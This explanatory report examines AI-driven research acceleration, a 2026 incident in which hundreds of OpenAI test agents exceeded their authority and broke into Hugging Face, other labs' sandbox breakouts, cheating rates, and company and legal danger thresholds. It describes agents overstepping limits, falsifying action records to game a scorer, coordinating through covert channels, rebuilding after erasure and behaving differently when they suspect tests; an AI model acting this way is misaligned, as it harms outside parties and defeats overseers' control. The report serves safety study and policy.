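Outsiders can't properly check the estimate of a factor of two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, since a method that doubles the pace of research would be very valuable to a competitor. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to combine it. The estimate is a serious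 one by people who saw the evidence, but it could easily be off by a wide margin.

METR's October estimate does support a criticism METR made in May. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do the whole job. If the estimate is roughly right, that speedup had happened by the autumn.

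### Why faster tasks need not mean faster progress

In a hypothetical ten-week project, researchers spend four weeks writing code, four waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, and two deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If agents double the speed of coding, the project takes eight weeks, a speed-up of only 1.25 times. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take six weeks, a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

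In general, if AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

This formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, implies that a company can't double its pace unless AI speeds up tasks that took at least half of the working time. In the example, agents that only wrote code could never double the pace. So if METR's factor of two is correct, agents at Anthropic probably help with much more than coding, or coding was an unusually large part of the work.

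The formula holds only if people keep working in the same way, which they may not. When code takes little effort to write, researchers can run ten small experiments to find out which large one should get the chips, and save weeks of waiting. Agents can also make the experiments run faster, as the participants in METR's pilot were trying to do. Both would raise the overall speed-up above what the formula gives.

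Researchers usually try their most promising ideas first, so twice as many experiments tend to produce less than twice as many discoveries. A company's models may also be improving faster because it bought more chips or hired more people. To isolate the effect of AI, METR has to estimate how fast Anthropic would have progressed without it, which nobody can observe.

### When would AI research sustain itself?

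Some researchers fear that AI progress could enter a feedback loop, in which better models do better research that produces still better models. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement speeds up research compared with how much harder the next improvement is to find. A commentary by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, published by METR in July 2026, discusses an economic model of whether the feedback could be strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

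Progress in AI could speed up or slow down as AI does more of the research. Suppose it takes 12 months to double the capability of AI models, by some agreed measure, and that each doubling also doubles the speed of research. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next one takes nine months (12 × 1.5 ÷ 2) and the one after that takes under seven. Progress keeps accelerating until something else, such as a shortage of chips, limits it. But if each doubling requires three times as much research as the last, the next one takes 18 months and the one after that takes 27.

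No single speed-up figure can therefore prove that AI research is sustaining itself. A company with a constant speed-up of two makes progress twice as fast as it otherwise would, which is alarming if safety work doesn't keep up, but its progress doesn't keep accelerating. Better evidence would be a speed-up that rose with each new model, so that equal improvements came at shorter and shorter intervals while staff and computing power stayed the same. But AI companies keep adding both, so an analyst would have to subtract their effect.

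A sustained speed-up of well over tenfold would still suggest that agents had taken over nearly all the work, including choosing experiments and interpreting results. If people have to do a tenth of the work at their usual pace, the overall speed-up can't exceed tenfold, however fast the agents are. The evaluations that models designed for METR were poor, which suggests that models are not close to taking over this much of the work yet.

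A factor of two is well within what people can achieve while still making the main decisions. If METR repeated its assessment in mid-2027 and found a factor of four, with about the same staff and computing power, that would be much stronger evidence of a self-sustaining process.

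## What happened when AI agents exceeded their authority in 2026?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, although nobody had told them to. The agents kept a joint project going for days by dividing up the work and passing on their notes, whereas single agents still struggle with research projects that last weeks. The break-in is the best-documented case so far of agents exceeding their authority, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators all published accounts.

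### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI tested how well two models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model it had trained to be highly persistent. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so that the test would show the models' full ability. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes security expert Joshua Saxe as saying that companies have run tests like this for years.

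Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that the flaw can't be used in the intended way in 30% to 40% of them. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, with no internet access. But all of the agents could install software from the same internal repository, and they discovered that they could also use it to leave messages for each other.

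### Warnings before the attack

This had started two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note in the repository asking others to upload it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began leaving their own. By May 26 agents had also used the repository to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the notes and the internet access.

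On June 26, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the repository. A security alert the next day led staff to the test and the improvised message board, but the on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. It continued until the agents' traffic crashed the repository on July 4. OpenAI then rebuilt the repository, which erased the messages, and blocked the route to administrator control. It resumed its hacking tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the message board.

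Agents were back on the internet within about a day. OpenAI attributes this to training. It trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, but in rare cases agents had also learned to use improvised channels, and training then reinforced this behavior. The research model had gone through training while the first message board existed, so erasing the board did not remove the model's tendency to write messages.

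### From cheating to an attack

Late on July 8, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over 1,000 messages. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, says the agents took less than four hours to find a way to produce the correct flag for any task.

The agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail them for getting the flags the wrong way. They spent the next several days trying to deceive this scorer, though OpenAI wasn't running any such check.

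An agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began assigning work. METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier versions. Others tried to falsify the records of their actions or interfere with the grading. The agents also set up mailboxes and rules for vetoing one another's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they introduced cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message.

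Some agents also put the group ahead of their own tasks. Certain experiments were likely to crash whichever agent ran them, so recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Several volunteers ended their own runs this way. This is odd for a system aimed only at a high score on its own test, though many of the volunteers had already concluded that their own score was lost.

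On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them on the board. The next day agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. More than 90% of the agents then active on the board joined in.

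METR had a model classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. OpenAI's report describes the attack simply as an attempt to steal solutions. METR's account fits the evidence better, since the agents could already produce the flags, but the two motives overlap and METR didn't have time to check the classifications closely.

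Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all those METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR couldn't find out why. Most of the agents had already stopped by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

### How the companies found out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent system had attacked the company. Hugging Face didn't know whose system it was. The company's AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion, but when staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on the company's own computers.

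On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems, where agents had by then gained control of part of its cloud infrastructure. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled some of them because of the attack, and OpenAI then realized that the two incidents were the same, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI had taken about a week to learn what its agents had done, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

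OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on July 20. Responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and cut the research environment's network access. By July 23 OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but it found another version still in use on July 29. It also stopped training the research model and locked away its weights.

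OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training runs and tests. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But people did receive an alert on June 27, traced it to the right test, and let the test continue, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the monitoring.

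### What METR and Redwood Research found

METR researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra investigated the incident with Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board (1,206, according to CPO Magazine). Those agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

The investigators could read the agents' raw reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. Agents often acknowledged that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher to ask for data.

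METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none told one. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the fakes METR found were small trials aimed at fooling the scorer rather than people. However, a human investigator would read the same records, so the same technique could also deceive a person.

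The investigation had serious limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. That left out the training in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19. The team also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

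The transcripts were also far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR couldn't rule out that Sol had misled it. In one case, Sol didn't say explicitly that an agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. METR also worried that Sol might exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, so its errors could understate or overstate what happened. The basic counts are more reliable, because METR traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in its dataset.

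### How serious was it?

In a blog post after the report came out, Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The earlier cases typically involved one agent editing a test so that its own code would pass. In July, over a thousand agents cooperated for days, made sacrifices for one another and worked on ways to falsify their records. Cotra fears that a similar jump could lead agents to keep a hidden rogue deployment running inside an AI company, and she thinks they may be capable of this within about six months. Platformer, a technology newsletter, covered the debate her post started.

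The evidence supports her on how much had changed. It also contains two signs that agents could persist, though METR had considered persistence their main weakness in the spring. Agents rebuilt their message board within days of OpenAI erasing the first one. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access, so a group of agents could outlast any one of its members.

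"More than half of the way" is harder to defend as a measurement, because a sense of how far agents have come doesn't show how hard the remaining steps are. To take over, agents would have to hide from people who were looking for them and survive a determined effort to shut them down. In July they hardly tried to hide from people, and once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the tests within a day. The agents never found a general way to cheat the scorer, and they misunderstood how it worked. METR couldn't tell how much of their coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The remaining steps could be much harder than the ones agents have taken, or they could follow quickly if models keep improving.

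Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, took nearly the opposite view in Stokel-Walker's article. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that the system had cheated but hadn't gone rogue. He spoke the day after OpenAI went public, five weeks before the detailed reports.

Woodward was right that the agents' goal came from their task. Neither report describes agents seeking power for its own sake, and OpenAI had deliberately told them to hack something. But according to METR's reading of the prompt, the agents were required to use one particular flaw in one program. Forlini notes that OpenAI hasn't published the exact prompt. The agents knew that attacking Hugging Face broke those limits. Woodward's description also can't explain why some of them gave up their own tasks to help others without being asked.

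Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, took a position between the two in the same article. He called the behavior rogue in the sense that it went far beyond what OpenAI intended, without implying that the model had developed malicious goals. His interpretation fits the later evidence best. It is also worrying, because it means agents can attack another company with no motive beyond doing well on a test.

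The damage fell far short of a catastrophe as California's law defines it. The agents did engage in two kinds of conduct the law lists, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading their developer's control. But nobody died, and neither company has reported losses anywhere near $1 billion. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. The harm was limited partly by luck, because the agents were looking for clues about a scorer and had no reason to destroy anything. A group with a different aim could have done much more harm with the same access.

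### Other companies' tests

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behavior misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, but UK government testers reported one in a separate case.

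Meta and Google then confirmed similar break-ins, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Claude's conduct is easier to excuse than that of OpenAI's agents. A model that has been told everything is simulated might reasonably attack whatever it finds until it sees evidence that the targets are real, whereas OpenAI's agents recognized Hugging Face as a real company outside their task. All the cases came from tests that gave agents hacking tasks, so they provide little evidence of how often an agent doing ordinary work, such as accounting, would break into a system. But four leading developers failed to contain their own tests, and there may have been other break-ins that companies didn't find or disclose.

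### How common is this behavior?

Gray Swan, a security company, launched a public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 that measures how often agents cheat in 25 test scenarios. The results vary enormously:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
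| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The scores of Google's two models differ by a factor of almost eight, so an agent's developer is a poor guide to its behavior. The company whose agents attacked Hugging Face in July had the best score by December, which suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating when they try. But 25 scenarios can't cover every kind of cheating, and training against familiar kinds may leave unfamiliar ones in place.

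Even the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, matters at the scale on which companies now run agents, because 10,000 runs would include about 80 with cheating. The agents that used the message board in July were also a minority. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and if the total was 20,000, about 6% used the board. They were enough to matter because they could find one another and share what they learned.

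How often a model exceeds its authority depends heavily on the setting. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when it let them reason more. When it reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT customers, attempts to compromise its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about ordinary products, but less so about research and testing inside AI companies, where staff often remove those protections and use the most capable models.

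Anthropic found a similarly large fall from one model to the next. It put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that an agent is supposed to stay inside, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%.

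A drop that large probably reflects some real improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in a separate test, a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents put great effort into hiding their cheating from the scorer they imagined and almost none into hiding it from people, so their behavior depended on what they expected someone to check. A model that expects a safety test has a similar reason to behave well during it.

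Researchers could compare runs in which a model says it suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't, but there may be too few runs without suspicion. If Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion 96% of the time in Anthropic's sandbox too, it would voice none in only 40 of 1,000 runs. At a true violation rate of 3.1%, about one of those 40 would contain a violation, which is too few to tell whether the model behaves worse when it thinks the situation is real.

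## What danger thresholds have AI companies and governments set?

The leading AI companies have published rules for deciding when a model has become too dangerous to handle in the usual way. These rules are based on thresholds, each of which specifies a capability, a test or judgment that shows whether a model has it, and the response the company must make if it does. For example, a company might treat a model as dangerous if it can run a month-long research project without help. The company would have the model attempt ten such projects and, if five succeeded, require two people to approve each further use.

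Any part of this can fail. The description may be so vague that nobody can tell whether a model fits it. The test may miss the capability, perhaps because the model detects signs of a test and hides the capability. The response may also be too weak for the danger.

Other industries often use a risk threshold, which limits the probability of a given harm. Aviation regulators want any failure that would bring down an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. An AI company could limit the yearly chance of losing control of its agents to one in 10,000. A risk threshold is closer to what people care about, because the probability of harm also depends on the company's safeguards and on what its agents can access.

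Nobody knows how to measure the yearly chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe. After *n* years without an accident, we can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance of one is below about 3/*n*, so confirming that it is below one in 10,000 from experience alone would take about 30,000 years. Aircraft engineers get around this by testing parts separately and combining their failure rates, but nobody can divide a model's behavior into parts like that. Testing for a capability, however, can take a company only days. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore suggests that companies use probabilities of harm to help choose capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on capabilities.

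### Anthropic: a threshold met in advance

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds that bear on loss of control. One covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Such a system could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, such as by tampering with the training of its successor. Anthropic's planned response is mostly disclosure. Its risk reports describe what its models can do, how they tend to behave and how the company monitors them, and they rate the overall risk. Anthropic rated it "low" in August.

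The other threshold covers AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic currently applies it only to AI research. A model can meet it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, as long as automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

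Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally triple their computing power each year and also make their methods three times as efficient, their effective computing power grows 9-fold a year. To meet the threshold, a company would need to increase it 81-fold (9 × 9) in a single year, rather than 18-fold.

Anthropic stated that some of its 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5, did not cross the threshold, but it changed its position in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. In the November 2 version, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. In the November 10 version of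 the prospectus, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

The two statements are compatible, because the policy lets Anthropic count acceleration it expects. That is sensible, since benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic admits in the prospectus that it has failed to notice an acceleration until afterward. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts, because Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and its redactions kept METR from sharing the forecasts METR saw.

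In November METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the August report that progress was 1.97 times the baseline rate, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the threshold hadn't been crossed by then. By early November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that it had been (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

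METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It reasonably calls the threshold an "early warning". Crossing it means models may soon improve much faster than people can check them, not that the models are already out of control.

Anthropic's planned responses include ambitious security research, better testing of its safeguards, and systematic tests of Claude's behavior. The company also aims to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or models, which it calls "eyes on everything". That would help in cases like the deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster, where nobody was monitoring the agents. None of these measures requires Anthropic to stop developing or releasing models.

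On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with the pace of development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This went further than the responses planned in its policy, but the pause doesn't by itself limit what models do inside the company, where Anthropic sees a substantial part of the sabotage risk.

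Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. But a loophole remains if Anthropic considers the threshold met only because of progress it expects. It could then argue that no existing model is highly capable, so the requirement doesn't yet apply.

### OpenAI: High and Critical

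OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months. High requires stronger security. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.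 A commentary on this version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

OpenAI's Critical level is much harder to reach than Anthropic's research threshold. The measures differ, but a company whose rate of progress had doubled could meet Anthropic's threshold while falling far short of the fivefold speed-up that OpenAI's requires. Two companies with the same models could therefore truthfully give opposite answers about whether AI research has crossed a danger threshold.

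OpenAI's framework covers loss of control less thoroughly. The 2025 revision added "research" categories for models that conceal capabilities, evade safeguards, copy themselves or prevent shutdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI studies these abilities but did not give them High and Critical levels with set responses. Yet evading safeguards was a large part of what its agents did in July 2026.

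After the July break-in at Hugging Face, critics argued that OpenAI must already have reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the incident didn't count, OpenAI needed to "say much more" about how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the definition might require a more severe kind of vulnerability. The definition was too vague, because two informed readers could disagree about whether one of the best-documented AI incidents met it.

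OpenAI later announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to use them without step-by-step human help. OpenAI specified stronger safeguards and published the model's system card two days later. The Critical rating changed the conditions for release but did not prevent it, and OpenAI itself decided whether it had met those conditions.

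The July incident also affected training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behavior) and began rewriting its safety rules.

### Google DeepMind: undermining human control

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to setting a threshold for loss of control. It describes a model with enough awareness of its situation and enough stealth that, without additional safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". At this level, the framework suggests using software to monitor the model's written reasoning. Google calls this part of the framework exploratory, and the monitoring depends on models continuing to reason in writing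 that people can read.

Google has two thresholds for AI research. One covers models whose use has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating", and the other covers models that could "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" focused on improving AI. If a model crosses either one, Google calls for tighter security and a documented argument that the model is safe. It requires that argument before a public launch and before large-scale internal use. The internal requirement matters because models that automate research would be used mostly inside the company.

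Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither research threshold. That is weak evidence about its models a year later, given how fast agents improved at other companies.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task.

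A standard for behavior, rather than capability, stopped this model. Astra had already reached Critical for cybersecurity, and OpenAI had released it with extra safeguards. Safeguards are harder to add against a model that deceives the people checking it, so a behavioral standard makes sense even for a company that already has capability thresholds.

In November, OpenAI described its wider approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It keeps models in closed environments during research, tests their alignment and closely monitors them during internal use, and adds protections when it releases them. It says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month.

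OpenAI gave up a planned product in a very competitive market, which is good evidence that a safety standard can change a decision. But the decision depended on OpenAI's willingness to enforce its own standard. Jackson credits the company but objects to a private business deciding whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. OpenAI released a successor within about two months. It could have fixed the problem, or the new model could have been better at passing the tests, and outsiders would need their own tests to tell the difference.

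### Companies that set and revise their own limits

Jackson's objection applies to all of these policies. A company writes the threshold, usually runs the tests, decides whether the model has crossed it, and can change the wording if it dislikes the result. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks, but that nobody outside OpenAI tested it for self-improvement. A finding of danger in that category could hurt the company most, because it could halt the company's research.

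The record of revisions gives critics some support:

| Date | Company | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | A model's ability to copy itself and survive alone prompts more testing, instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards | Looser |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Splits its AI research threshold into automating entry-level research and dramatically accelerating progress | More detailed |
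| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allows itself to take rivals' releases into account when deciding whether to release a dangerous model | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Replaces its commitment to pause with public goals and with commitments that depend on competitors | Looser |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Lets the trust that helps oversee the company demand outside reviews of risk reports | Stricter |
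| July 2026 | Anthropic | Stops counting AI assistance that merely offsets a slowdown in progress | Harder to cross |

Anthropic's February policy change matters most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new version makes much stronger safety recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company still promises to delay development where necessary if it clearly leads the field in highly capable models, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures.

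Anthropic argues in its defense that the risk depends on every developer. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The argument is reasonable, but any company can use it, and if they all do, none of them will stop. It also depends on how a company judges its competitors, and each company has a commercial reason to judge in its own favor.

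The timing of the changes also looks bad. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that its threshold for entry-level research had been crossed. Two weeks later, it replaced its policy with one that has no such threshold, although it still analyzes the risk of sabotage in its risk reports. The July revision took effect on July 8, a week before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed the research threshold.

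Since the July change, Anthropic would not consider the threshold met if AI only kept progress steady, even if progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI's help. AI would have doubled the pace in that case, but a steady trend gives little reason to expect acceleration. The change matches the stated aim of detecting the start of dramatic self-improvement. It also gives a company more room to explain away a large effect, since nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI.

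Still, Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, under the revised wording and nine days before its shares began trading. A company that was only trying to avoid the threshold would be unlikely to do that. Securities law may have encouraged candor, since companies list their risks in a prospectus and can be sued for misleading investors.

The companies also say that they must revise these policies because the science is immature. Anthropic's early policy required tests on a fixed schedule, and the company admitted to finishing one round three days late, which it says gave its staff time to improve the tests. A rigid rule can produce worse testing, which is a reason to change the tests but doesn't justify weakening the response to a bad result. A company could make its revisions more credible by having outsiders approve any change that loosens a threshold its models are close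 to crossing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside companies with access similar to that of employees. He also wants speed limits to prevent full self-improvement and rules on the overall pace of development. He opposes stopping development altogether, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

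### What the law requires

Existing laws mostly make companies write thresholds and keep to them, while leaving the choice of threshold to the companies.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, which is little for companies of this size. A developer can loosen its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

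The European Union's code of practice goes further on thresholds by requiring a developer that signs it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and to estimate when it will go beyond the levels already reached. The developer must always assess certain risks, including loss of control. If the risk is unacceptable, it must act, which can mean withholding or withdrawing the model. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

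The documents that cover companies' legal duties are partly separate from their better-known voluntary policies. In May, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that covers its duties under the California and EU rules, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents. So a company could break a promise in its voluntary policy without breaking the law.

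Three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law, would give the government more direct power. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
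- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act addresses automated research most directly, because a rule on releases doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to take effect. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would apply from mid-2028, after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

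### Plans for an emergency

All of these rules aim to prevent a disaster, and governments have done much less to plan for one. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), RAND, a research organization that advises governments, urges them and AI developers to prepare to detect when people have lost control of an AI system, escalate the incident to people with the authority to act, and contain it.

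The July incident supports that advice, because OpenAI let its test continue after an early alert and Hugging Face didn't know whom to call. An agreed definition of an emergency, and a contact at each company who could stop a test at any hour, might have saved days.

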